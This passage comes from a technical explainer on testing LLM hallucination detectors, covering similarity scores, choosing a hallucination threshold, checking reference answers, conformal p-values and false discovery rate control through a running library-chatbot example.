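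Another experiment tested whether elaborations caused the mistaken flags. The researchers started with 140 answers that both people had accepted and used GPT-5.6 Sol to delete everything except the core answer, without changing or adding a word. Two deletions failed a human check, which left 138 pairs. The average length fell from 48 words to 16. Under the faithfulness rule, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers (53%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23%). Elaboration therefore accounts for more than half of these false alarms, but not all of them.

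The κ values under the factual rule are high partly because the people who labelled the answers followed the same rule. Someone who wanted to catch every unsupported claim would need different labels and might rank the methods differently. Of the 900 answers, 258 broke off at a length limit. On those, GPT-5-mini's κ under the factual rule was 0.53, compared with 0.80 on complete answers, so the judges may be less reliable on long replies.

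The factual rule also changes what S measures. The judge must use its own knowledge to check details that the reference omits, so S no longer depends only on the two texts. This should bring S closer to the truth when the judge knows the subject, but if the judge shares a misconception with the model it is grading, it will miss the error.

### When a document serves as the reference

Sinha (2025) studied systems that retrieve documents and answer from them in *The Semantic Illusion*. The documents act as the reference, and a hallucination is a statement they don't support. The embedding score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the response and its closest document. The entailment score is 1 minus the entailment probability of the response's least supported sentence, with each sentence judged against the document that best supports it. Sinha averaged these with a third score, the share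 of important words that have no close match in the documents.

Like the hospital in the earlier example, Sinha took "the response is hallucinated" as the null hypothesis, with a cut-off meant to catch 95% of hallucinations:

| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Hallucinations caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 95% | 100% |
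| RAGTruth | Six language models | 95% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 97% | 50% |

Answers that belong to a different question are easy to spot, since they have little to do with the document. Such answers had an average S of 0.49, compared with 0.11 for faithful answers. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 for hallucinations and 0.30 for faithful responses, and the cut-off that caught 95% of the hallucinations also flagged every faithful response. Replacing the combined score with OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-large made no difference. A combination of two entailment models did better but still flagged 57% of the faithful responses.

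Sinha uses the term "semantic illusion" for cases where a response stays close to its source in topic and style but gets a fact wrong. As evidence that these errors are detectable, Sinha reports that a language model acting as judge had a false alarm rate of only 7% on HaluEval. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-4 named in the abstract. It caught only 67% of the hallucinations, compared with about 95% for the embeddings, so the two false alarm rates are not directly comparable.

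Sinha estimates that embeddings set to catch 67% of hallucinated responses would also flag about 78% of faithful ones. This supports the judge's advantage, but it is strange that the embeddings would do worse than random flagging, which would flag only 67% of faithful responses at the same catch rate. Many of the hallucinated responses must have been among those closest to the documents. Length may be one reason, since Janiak and colleagues found that HaluEval's hallucinated answers tend to be longer than its correct ones, and a longer answer has more opportunity to resemble a document.

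The paper wrongly says that the direction of the score is reversed on WikiBio, with hallucinations scoring higher than faithful texts, "opposite to HaluEval". In its own results, hallucinations scored higher on average on both datasets (0.162 to 0.066 on WikiBio and 0.332 to 0.302 on HaluEval), and the gap was larger on WikiBio. The 50% false alarm rate on WikiBio is very uncertain because 92% of the 238 texts were hallucinated, leaving fewer than 20 faithful ones.

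A short answer may be far from a long document because it covers so little of it, so these rates don't transfer directly to tests that use a verified reference answer. The contrast between swapped and genuine errors probably does apply to those tests, so testers who check a score on artificial mistakes may wrongly conclude that it works on the mistakes their model actually makes.

### What speaks for each score

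ROUGE-L takes very little compute, gives the same result every time, and produces scores that are easy to explain. It is a reasonable choice when the model must reply with only a name or phrase and the references have the same form. For dates and quantities, comparing the numbers exactly would be safer.

Embedding distance suits cases where correct answers vary widely in wording and the likely errors are answers about the wrong thing, like the swapped answers in Sinha's data. It can also compare texts in different languages, which is why Fallah and colleagues chose the embedding model LaBSE for a task that included translation. Embedding distance should not be the only score where a "not" or a changed dose matters.

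BERTScore's advantage is that its best cut-off is fairly stable across models. In Valjakka and colleagues' experiment, it stayed between 0.84 and 0.86 for all three models, while ROUGE-L's best cut-off more than doubled between Mistral-7B and the other two. BERTScore similarities are so high that c has to be about 0.15, and a threshold of 0.7 borrowed from another score would accept practically every answer.

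Entailment is worth using when the reference is complete and additions are unwelcome. If a hospital wants answers about drug doses to contain nothing beyond the approved text, it might prefer a score that flags every unsupported sentence, even the true ones. But entailment models don't reliably detect reversals. One that Frias tried had an AUROC of 0.831 on one set of altered instructions and 0.533 on a separately written set.

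For open questions with short references, a capable judge with the factual rule is the best supported choice. Its main disadvantages, cost and speed, matter less here than in most uses of a judge, because testers calculate S only for answers that already have references. Sinha paid about two cents for 200 verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, so grading the library's 1,200 past answers at that rate would cost about 12 cents. A verdict makes S either 0 or 1, so testers can't usefully adjust c. Testers who want a graded score can ask the judge for the probability that the answer is wrong.

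A judge's verdicts may change when its provider updates the model, so testers should record the version and regrade the whole calibration set if they switch versions. They should also have people label a sample of answers by the rule they intend to enforce. Valjakka and colleagues recommend this check for any automatic score, and it would have shown the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 before anyone relied on either.

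## Setting the threshold and building the reference set

A tester picks both the threshold c and the significance level α in advance, so they are easy to confuse. The threshold defines which answers count as hallucinations, while α limits how often the test makes one kind of mistake. Changing α therefore changes which answers the test flags, but not which answers are hallucinations.

### How c changes the labels

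Suppose the library's staff compare ten of the chatbot's answers with their references and get these values of S:

0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.46, 0.57, 0.64, 0.73, 0.88

A detector without access to the references flagged three of the ten answers, those with an S of 0.57, 0.73 and 0.88. The table shows the results for the same ten answers and flags at three values of c.

| c | Hallucinated answers | Acceptable answers flagged | Hallucinated answers flagged |
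|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 7 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 2 |

The base rate, the share of answers that are hallucinated, falls from 70% to 20% although the chatbot hasn't changed. The null hypothesis changes too. For the answer with an S of 0.57, "S is at most 0.7" is true but "S is at most 0.3" is false. Lowering α would only make the detector flag fewer answers, without changing the base rate.

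The detector's power also rises from 43% to 100%. With a lenient c, the detector only has to catch the answers furthest from their references, which are probably the easiest to catch, so a team could raise its reported power without improving its detector.

### Cut-offs in published work

Valjakka and colleagues list the rules that several 2024 papers on hallucination detection used to label answers. Duan and colleagues, Qiu and Miikkulainen, Chen and colleagues, and Yin and colleagues required a minimum similarity to the reference. The table adds the rule from Tian and Shen and converts each minimum to a value of c.

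| Score | Minimum similarity | c | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.3 | 0.7 | Qiu and Miikkulainen; Yin and colleagues (as a secondary check) |
| ROUGE-L | 0.5 | 0.5 | Duan and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Yin and colleagues |
| Embedding similarity | 0.3 | 0.7 | Tian and Shen |
| Embedding similarity | 0.5 | 0.5 | Duan and colleagues |
| Embedding similarity | 0.9 | 0.1 | Chen and colleagues |

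For embeddings, c ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. Unrelated sentences often have a similarity well above 0.3, so a minimum similarity of 0.3 accepts almost any answer on the right topic, while a minimum of 0.9 probably rejects many correct answers that add a detail. Tian and Shen justify 0.7 as consistent with earlier work by Gui, Jin and Ren. They use 0.7 again for image captions, where S comes from ROUGE-L and the same number is a very different standard.

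Power or AUROC figures from papers with different labelling rules are therefore not comparable. To compare two detectors, a researcher should run both on the same answers with the same labels, report the base rate, and repeat the comparison at several values of c. If the better detector changes with c, the result depends on the labelling rule. Publishing S for each answer, not just the labels, lets others run this check.

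### Choosing c from hand-labelled answers

A better choice of c is the value that best separates true answers from false ones. Finding it requires people to label a sample of answers for factual correctness, preferably without seeing S.

The labellers need a written rule because many answers are partly right. For example, one reply to a question from Tian and Shen about when the rapper Proof died gives the correct date but lists his home city as Flint instead of Detroit, the city in the reference answer. Under the factual rule that Valjakka and colleagues used, the wrong city makes the whole answer hallucinated. A library that only needs the date might accept the answer.

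Two people should label part of the sample independently, because raters differ in their knowledge and in what they call a hallucination (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024, *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*). But agreement doesn't prove that they followed the rule. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), raters marked as incorrect many replies that only asked for missing information, although these were abstentions under the study's rubric. Both raters made this error on all 19 such replies that they both labelled. The researchers then reviewed 468 replies and relabelled 247 of them.

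Suppose the library's staff label 200 answers, 160 true and 40 false. They then try a range of values for c and count the false answers accepted and the true answers rejected at each. The last two columns give the weighted error total, first with both errors weighted equally, then with accepting a false answer weighted five times as heavily as rejecting a true one.

| c | True answers labelled hallucinated | False answers labelled acceptable | Cost, equal weights | Cost, weights 1 and 5 |
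|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 2 | 62 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 32 | 5 | 37 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 12 | 26 | 74 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 17 | 23 | 91 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 26 | 28 | 132 |

The staff would choose 0.6 with equal weights and 0.4 with unequal weights. Valentin and colleagues recommend the same kind of weighing for a different cut-off, the predicted probability at which a detector flags an answer. A hospital that lowers c because wrong doses are dangerous, and then raises α for the same reason, counts that danger twice and may flag far more answers than it intended.

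The staff should then check their choice on answers they didn't use to make it. Say they label another 100, and c = 0.4 produces 18 errors on true answers and 3 on false ones. The cost is 33, or 66 per 200 answers, compared with 57 in the original sample. Some deterioration is normal, because the staff picked c to suit the original answers. When Valjakka and colleagues tuned and tested a BERTScore cut-off on the same Llama-3-8B answers, its κ with the human labels was 0.387. It fell to 0.318 on held-out answers.

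If the cost is high at every cut-off c, the staff need a different score. They should also repeat the exercise for each new model, because the best cut-off can depend on how long a model's answers are.

### A limit on false answers that pass

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) offer a way to choose the cut-off with a statistical guarantee. Their system makes a language model reply "I don't know" when too few of its repeated answers agree. They checked 100 question-answer pairs by hand to set a rule for whether an answer matched its reference, then used that rule to measure how often the remaining answers were wrong.

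For TriviaQA, a dataset of quiz questions with short answers, the researchers used recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Requiring a recall of at least 0.5 led to no mistakes on the 100 pairs. On a dataset with longer answers, the same rule led to 13 mistakes. The researchers therefore asked the language model to rate each answer's similarity to the reference from 1 to 10, and requiring a rating of at least 7 reduced the mistakes to 4.

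The guarantee concerns false answers that pass as matches. If k of n hand-checked answers are false but pass, the tester chooses the most lenient cut-off for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

With 4 such answers out of 100, the left side is 5/101, or about 5%. If new answers are exchangeable with the checked ones, the chance that a new answer is false and still passes is at most 5%, averaged over possible samples of 100. So the true error rate should be at most about 5 percentage points higher than the rate the matching rule reports. (The formula printed in the paper counts all answers that fail to match, which contradicts the paper's own description and is presumably a slip.)

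In the library's sample, the left side is 6/201 (3.0%) at c = 0.4 and 13/201 (6.5%) at c = 0.5, so 0.4 is the highest value in the table that meets a limit of 5%. However, the limit is a share of all answers, and 5 of the 40 false answers (12.5%) still pass at c = 0.4.

The guarantee also does not limit how many true answers fail to match, so a rule that rejected every answer would satisfy it. At c = 0.4, the library mislabels 32 of its 160 true answers, and the staff need the table of costs to decide whether that is acceptable.

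### Collecting questions and answers

The questions should be a random sample of what people actually ask. Tian and Shen suggest curated benchmarks or periodic human annotation where verified references are scarce, but they warn that reliability then depends on how good and representative those references are. Public datasets can reflect the habits of the people who wrote them. When Google built SimpleQA Verified, it found that the original SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, which few library visitors will ask about.

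For every answer, the staff should record the date, the model's version, its instructions and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are. After a model update, they can keep the questions and references but need new answers and new values of S. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of correctness on early versions of open models and tested them on later versions. On questions that one version got right and another got wrong, these predictors did worse than ones trained on the later versions, even when the two did about equally well on the full set of questions. The versions came from different stages of training, so they probably differed more than a commercial model does before and after a small update.

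The collected questions also need to be split into separate groups for choosing c, building the detector, setting its cut-off and running the final check. Tian and Shen, for instance, split 1,473 pairs into 1,040 for calibration, 140 for validation and 293 for testing. All answers to a question and to close rewordings of it belong in the same group. Otherwise, a detector can learn that the chatbot fails on a particular question and, if that question is also in the final check, appear more accurate than it will be on new ones. A thousand answers to 100 questions also contain less information than answers to a thousand different questions.

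### Writing the references

Some questions have several correct answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?", to which a peak, a state and a country are all correct replies. With several references y₁ to yₖ, the staff can use the smallest dissimilarity:

S = min { S(y₁, answer), …, S(yₖ, answer) }

Adding a reference can lower S but never raise it, for false answers as well as true ones, so the staff should complete the list before they choose c. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), two annotators independently checked that each listed answer was true and that none was missing, and a third annotator settled the disagreements they couldn't resolve. For quantities, a range works better than a list. SimpleQA Verified gives the longitude of Lilongwe as 33.7738 but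 accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022.

Other answers change over time. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) mentions a TriviaQA question about the last British man to reach a Grand Slam singles final. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) used web searches to find current answers to such questions in five standard datasets. By July 2025, between 24% (Natural Questions) and 64% (BoolQ) of the reference answers no longer matched the retrieved ones. Both of these datasets date from 2019, so a dataset's age is a poor guide to how outdated it is. Some mismatches must be search errors, because people judged only about 90% of the retrieved answers accurate. On the same questions, 17% to 24% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, depending on the dataset, were up to date but marked wrong because they didn't match the old reference. Every reference answer that could change should therefore include the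 date when someone last checked it.

Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem. One TriviaQA question asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". The reference answer is Mendelssohn, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer, Wagner, counts as wrong, although Wagner did write "Here Comes the Bride". Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), who give this example in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model as a classifier to find questions with no single clear interpretation. The classifier flagged 16% of the TriviaQA questions they sampled and 53% of those in FRAMES, a dataset of questions that combine several facts. These shares are rough because the classifier was right only 71% to 77% of the time on questions with known labels.

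*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic dataset, revised or removed ambiguous questions before collecting any answers. That is sensible for a benchmark, but library visitors will still ask ambiguous questions. If the calibration set has none, it is no longer exchangeable with the questions the chatbot receives, and the guaranteed error rate applies only to clear ones. The staff could apply the same filter to visitors' questions, so that the chatbot asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous and the test covers only questions that pass. Alternatively, they could keep ambiguous questions in the calibration set and list a reference answer for each reasonable interpretation.

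### How many references are wrong

The checks behind SimpleQA Verified give some idea of how common bad references are. Google compared 1,218 of the original SimpleQA questions with their sources and with the results of search-equipped models. It removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting answers, then another 44 whose numerical answers differed too much between sources. The removed questions are 12% of the 1,218, and this doesn't count the references that Google corrected.

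The rate for SimpleQA as a whole may be lower, because Google had already favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and every model might seem to fail a question if its reference answer is wrong. Removing the 145 questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 56.5, and adding ranges for numerical answers raised it to 58.4, with no change to the model.

A medical dataset may have more errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that an automated auditor flagged 279 of 1,047 reference answers (27%) in MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, as likely errors. Physicians agreed with the auditor in all seven reviews reported for this stage, but that is too few to confirm the overall rate. By contrast, Wang and colleagues checked samples from the three question sets they used, including TriviaQA, and judged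 the quality high. Because error rates can differ this much between datasets, a team has to check a sample of its own references.

### What wrong labels do to the test

Suppose 100 of the library's 1,000 answers labelled acceptable are false, either because c is too lenient or because the references contain the same mistakes. A 5% false alarm limit applies to all 1,000, so flagging one of the 100 false answers counts as a false alarm, just as flagging one of the 900 true ones does.

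The effect on the true answers depends on how the detector scores the false ones. The test flags answers that score as high as the top 50 of the 1,000:

| False answers among the top 50 | False answers flagged | True answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 of 100 | 20 of 900 (2.2%) |
| 5 | 5 of 100 | 45 of 900 (5.0%) |
| 0 | 0 of 100 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version of this. If the calibration set contains n₀ good cases and n₁ bad ones, the false alarm rate for good cases is at most

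α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

where F is the expected share of bad cases that score no higher than the cut-off. With 30 of the 100 false answers above it, F is 0.7 and the limit is 2.2%, as in the table. In their experiments on nine datasets of images and tabular records, bad cases usually scored high. The tests therefore raised fewer false alarms than allowed but also missed more of the cases they were meant to catch.

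If a hallucination is a misconception that the model consistently repeats and that is also in the reference, a detector that looks for disagreement will give it a low score. The false alarm rate then rises only slightly, to at most 5.6% in this example, but the test catches none of the false answers.

The opposite labelling error removes true answers from the acceptable group. If most of these have high detector scores, perhaps because hard questions also have worse references, the cut-off will be too low and the test will flag more than 5% of true answers. Bashari and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by deleting the highest-scoring calibration cases without checking them. In their image datasets, with 3% bad cases and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the actual rate rose to 2.7%.

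Results were much better when people checked the 50 highest-scoring cases and deleted only the bad ones. The false alarm rate was then 1.0%, and power was 52% higher than with the uncleaned set, close to the 55% gain from removing every bad case. Checking 50 random cases and calibrating on those alone gave no power, because the smallest p-value that 50 cases can produce is 1/51, or about 2%.

Their proof covers checks of up to α(n + 1) cases, which is 50 for the library's 1,000 answers and an α of 0.05. Checking only the highest-scoring answers would miss misconceptions that the chatbot repeats consistently, so the staff should also check a random sample of low-scoring answers against sources other than the references.

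## Calibrating a flag with conformal p-values

Once the library's staff have chosen c and checked their references, they need a rule for flagging new answers, which have no reference. Conformal p-values provide a rule with a guaranteed limit on one kind of error, however badly the staff predict S. The p-value has two versions, which limit different errors and can lead to opposite decisions about the same answer. With either version, limiting the share of flags that are wrong takes a further step.

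### From past answers to a flag

Suppose the staff have 1,600 past answers with references. They proceed as follows:

1. Calculate S for every past answer, and label the answer acceptable if S is at most c.
2. Use 600 of the answers to train a risk score, g, which predicts how likely S is to exceed c. The score can use the question, the chatbot's answer and signals such as disagreement among repeated replies, but not the reference.
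3. Calculate g for the other 1,000 answers, which form the calibration set.
4. When a visitor asks a new question, calculate g for the chatbot's answer. Count the acceptable calibration answers whose g is at least as high, and call this number k.
5. Convert k into a p-value, and flag the answer if the p-value is at most α.

If k is small, few acceptable answers looked as risky as the new one, which is evidence that the new one is hallucinated.

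Only the order of the risk scores affects k, so g doesn't have to be an accurate probability. Dividing every score by ten would leave all the flags unchanged. Jin and Candès argue that the ideal score ranks cases by their true probability of exceeding the threshold.

The staff need a separate set of answers for each of three tasks: choosing c, training g and calibration. A formula fitted to the calibration set would tend to give the acceptable answers in that set lower risk scores than equally good new ones, so too many new answers would look unusual.

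Tied scores are common when g is something like a count of disagreements out of ten. Step 4 includes ties in k, which keeps the error limit valid but reduces power somewhat. Jin and Candès instead break ties at random, which recovers the power but can give two answers with the same risk score different verdicts.

### Two p-values from one count

Let n be the number of calibration answers and n₀ the number of those that are acceptable. The two p-values are:

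joint p-value = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

class-conditional p-value = (1 + k) / (n₀ + 1)

The library has n = 1,000 and n₀ = 800. If k is 44 for a new answer, the joint p-value is 45/1,001, or 0.045, and the class-conditional p-value is 45/801, or 0.056. With α at 0.05, only the joint p-value leads to a flag.

The class-conditional p-value limits the false alarm rate for the same reason the earlier top-five rule does. If the cases are exchangeable, an acceptable new answer is equally likely to hold any of the 801 places in a ranking of acceptable answers from most to least risky. Its place is 1 + k, and its p-value is at most 0.05 only in the first 40 places, so the chance of a false alarm is 40/801, just under 5%.

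For the joint p-value, we can rank all 1,001 answers by risk score but move every hallucinated one to the bottom. An acceptable new answer is still in place 1 + k, because only acceptable answers can be ahead of it. The joint p-value is at most 0.05 in the first 50 places, and the new answer has a 50 in 1,001 chance of being in one of them. So the chance that an answer is both acceptable and flagged is at most 5%.

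| Version | Largest k that leads to a flag | What the 5% limits |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 49 | Acceptable answers flagged, as a share of all answers |
| Class-conditional | 39 | Acceptable answers flagged, as a share of acceptable answers |

If 800 of 1,000 new answers are acceptable, the joint version flags about 50 of those 800 and the class-conditional version about 40. The joint version's false alarm rate is therefore about 6.2%, and staff would be wrong to advertise it as 5%.

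When the threshold is fixed, Jin and Candès recommend moving the hallucinated answers to the bottom. This version had the highest power of their three conformal methods in simulations. The joint p-value described earlier, which counted shortfalls between predicted and actual S, is also valid but had the lowest power.

For a promised false alarm rate, the class-conditional p-value is the better choice. It also needs a weaker assumption, because only new acceptable answers have to be exchangeable with the acceptable calibration answers. If the chatbot starts to hallucinate more often, or in a new way, the false alarm rate stays within its limit, though the test may miss the new errors. The joint p-value suits staff who care about the total number of mistaken flags, perhaps because a librarian has to deal with each one.

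*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) applies class-conditional p-values to a simulated electricity grid, in which programs forecast demand, estimate voltages and decide how to use batteries and solar power. A program's claim counts as a hallucination if it differs from the simulated physical value by more than a set tolerance, which corresponds to c. Although the false alarm rate was within 0.17 percentage points of its target when no errors had been inserted, the method missed most messages that were out of date but internally consistent.

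### How many flags are wrong

In the library's first test, 43% of the flags were mistaken even though the false alarm rate was 5%.

In general, if π is the share of answers that are hallucinated,

share of flags that are wrong = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π]

The table applies this formula to a test with a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 50%.

| Hallucinated answers | Wrong flags per 1,000 answers | Correct flags per 1,000 answers | Share of flags that are wrong |
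|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 25 | 66% |
| 1% | 49.5 | 5 | 91% |

The test is equally good in all three rows. Replacing a chatbot with a more accurate one would therefore make the flags less trustworthy, unless the staff also changed the cut-off.

Better detection can't fully solve this problem. If 5% of answers are hallucinated and the false alarm rate stays at 5%, even a test that caught every hallucination would be wrong in 49% of its flags. To bring the share of false flags down to 10% with a power of 50%, the staff would need a false alarm rate of about 0.3%. A cut-off that strict would also lower the power, so the rate would have to be lower still.

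Jin and Candès found the same problem in data on 41,127 molecules tested for activity against HIV, of which about 3% were active. They used a neural network and a calibration set to give each molecule a 90% prediction set, a list of possible labels that contains the right one 90% of the time. Each set contained either "active" alone or both labels. About 80% of the molecules whose set contained only "active" were in fact inactive, though a researcher who selected them might expect only about 10% to be. Even with 99% prediction sets, more than 35% of such selections were inactive.

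The prediction sets did contain the right label at the guaranteed rate. But a set that lists both labels can't be wrong, so all the errors were among the selected molecules, those with "active" as their only label. The percentages imply that about 125 of every 1,000 molecules were selected and that about 100 of those were inactive. Those 100 are 10% of all the molecules but 80% of the selected ones.

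### Limiting the share of wrong flags in a batch

Staff who review a whole batch of answers at once, such as the past week's, can limit the false discovery rate instead. This is the share of flags in a batch that are wrong, averaged over possible batches and calibration sets, with a batch that gets no flags counting as zero. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. For m answers and a target rate q, it works like this:

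1. Calculate a p-value for each answer and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with q/m, the second smallest with 2q/m, and so on up to q.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is no larger than its limit, and flag that answer and all those before it.

With joint p-values, this is the same as estimating the share of wrong flags at every possible cut-off on g and taking the lowest cut-off at which the estimate is at most q. Gui and colleagues give the equivalent formula for their own method. If R new answers have a risk score at or above the cut-off, and k acceptable calibration answers do, then

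estimated share of wrong flags = [m / (n + 1)] × (1 + k) / R

The calibration set shows how many acceptable answers to expect above the cut-off, and multiplying by m/(n + 1) scales that number to the batch size. The table shows four possible cut-offs for a batch of 500 answers, using the library's 1,000 calibration answers.

| Cut-off on g | k | R | Estimated share of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
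| 0.9 | 2 | 18 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 30 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 19 | 48 | 21% |
| 0.6 | 44 | 75 | 30% |

If these are the only cut-offs available and the target is 10%, the staff flag 18 answers. An answer with a g of 0.6 has a joint p-value of 0.045, which would be low enough to flag it if the staff tested it alone at the 5% level. But if they flagged every answer with a p-value of 0.045 or less, about 30% of the flags would be wrong.

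The p-values in a batch aren't independent, because they all use the same calibration set. Jin and Candès prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below q if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. The share of wrong flags in a single batch can exceed q, since the limit applies to the average.

The size of the calibration set limits what the procedure can flag. With 1,000 calibration answers, the smallest possible joint p-value is 1/1,001. When m = 500 and q = 0.1, the limits first exceed that value at the fifth place in the list, so the procedure flags either no answers or at least five. The older Bonferroni correction, which flags only answers with a p-value of at most q/m, would need at least 4,999 calibration answers to flag any.

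Jin and Candès ran the procedure on the HIV data 100 times, each time with a different random split and about 8,000 molecules to choose from.

| Target false discovery rate | Actual rate | Molecules selected, on average | Active molecules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 26.5 | 8% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 64 | 17% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 240 | 41% |

The actual rates were very close to the targets, but more than nine in ten active molecules went undiscovered at a strict target rate. The same tradeoff would apply to hallucinations that are equally rare and equally hard to predict. The network was small and trained only briefly, so a better predictor would probably find more active molecules at each target rate.

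Class-conditional p-values also work with the procedure but give it less power, because they are larger than the joint p-values whenever the calibration set includes a hallucinated answer. The difference was slight in the HIV data, where 97% of the molecules were inactive. It would matter more for a chatbot that hallucinates half the time, since each class-conditional p-value would be about twice the joint one.

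The same procedure can combine several risk scores for a single answer. If the staff tested four scores separately at the 5% level and flagged the answer whenever any p-value was low enough, the false alarm rate could reach 20%. Li and colleagues sort the p-values of an answer's K scores and compare the j-th smallest with

(α / H) × (j / K), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

They also divide each limit by a number slightly above 1 to allow for chance variation in the calibration set. Even without that adjustment, when K is 4 and α is 0.1, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.012, or the second smallest at most 0.024, and so on.

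At a false alarm rate of 10%, their method detected 57% to 71% of the prompts likely to produce hallucinations in CoQA, a dataset of questions about short passages, and 82% to 91% in TriviaQA. In these experiments, the researchers adjusted α/H until the observed false alarm rate was 10% instead of using the formula's limits. They also used only 1,000 calibration prompts, fewer than their theory requires. The guaranteed version would probably detect a smaller share of the prompts likely to produce hallucinations.

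### Certifying answers with Conformal Alignment

Gui and colleagues' method, Conformal Alignment, is older than Tian and Shen's test and uses the opposite null hypothesis, that an output is unacceptable. Their alignment score, A, measures how well an output matches a reference, so higher is better and an output is unacceptable if A is at most c. They train a predictor of A and calculate, for each new output,

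p = (1 + k′) / (n + 1)

where k′ is the number of unacceptable calibration outputs with a predicted score at least as high as the new one's. This is a joint p-value with the two classes exchanged. They then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and certify the selected outputs. If the new and calibration cases are exchangeable, the share of certified outputs that are unacceptable is, on average, at most the target. For the hospital in the earlier example, this limits the rate that matters most to its doctors, the share of certified doses that are hallucinated.

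When hallucinations are rare, the target is much easier to meet for certified answers than for flags. If 95% of a chatbot's answers are acceptable, certifying all of them gives a false discovery rate of 5%. In the earlier table, two thirds of the flags are wrong at the same 5% base rate.

In the main experiment, two open models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, answered TriviaQA questions from a set of 8,000. An answer was acceptable if its ROUGE-L similarity to a reference was at least 0.3. The predictor was a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns several measurements into a probability. Its inputs included the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true, the number of different meanings among 20 replies to the same question, and several measures of how similar those replies were.

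The researchers tried reference sets of 100, 500 and 2,000 questions. They used 20% of each set for tuning, 50% for training the predictor and 30% for calibration, then selected from 500 new questions. They repeated each experiment 500 times, and the false discovery rate stayed within its target.

The method's power depended heavily on the model. At a target of 5%, it certified about half of LLaMA's acceptable answers and almost none of OPT's. About a quarter of LLaMA's answers were unacceptable, compared with half of OPT's. Gui and colleagues attribute the difference in power to the stronger model giving clearer signals as well as better answers.

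They also tried certifying an answer whenever the model's own estimate of the probability that it was right was at least one minus the target false discovery rate, such as 95% for a target of 5%. This failed to keep the false discovery rate within the target, and it certified fewer acceptable answers than Conformal Alignment.

For OPT, the most useful single inputs measured how many words the 20 replies shared, and the model's own estimate was among the least useful. This ranking warrants some caution because ROUGE-L also measures shared words. Long, varied replies may score badly on both even when correct.

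Gui and colleagues conclude that a few hundred references are enough, and that adding more mainly makes the results more stable. The p-value formula shows why very small sets are risky at strict targets. With 100 references, only 30 are left for calibration, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/31. At a target of 5%, the method must then certify either none of the 500 new answers or at least 323 of them. The 323 minimum falls to 67 with 500 references and to 17 with 2,000.

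In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model to write reports on chest X-rays. An automatic labeller converted each generated report, and the radiologist's report on the same X-ray, into 14 yes-or-no findings. A generated report was acceptable if at least 12 of the 14 matched. As with the questions, the false discovery rate stayed on target and 500 references were enough, but power was lower.

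These results apply only to acceptability as the labeller measures it. A report could miss two of the radiologist's findings and still count as acceptable, and the labeller can disagree with human readers, as Gui and colleagues acknowledge. If a hospital certified reports at a 1% target, about 99% of the certified reports would pass this check, but fewer might be safe to use.

### FactTest and the risk of an unlucky calibration set

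The guarantees so far are averages over possible calibration sets, but the library has only one set. With 800 acceptable calibration answers and α at 0.05, the class-conditional rule flags an answer when k is at most 39. If the risk scores have no ties, the actual false alarm rate will be above 5% for almost half of all possible calibration sets, but above 6.5% for only about 3% of them.

The variation can be larger in practice. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove doubtful claims from a model's answer until the rest is likely to be correct. Over 1,000 random splits of their data, the average share of correct outputs closely matched the target, but the share varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

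FactTest (Nie et al.) addresses this with a stronger guarantee. Its null hypothesis is that the model's answer is wrong. The tester chooses α and δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the Type I error rate is at most α.

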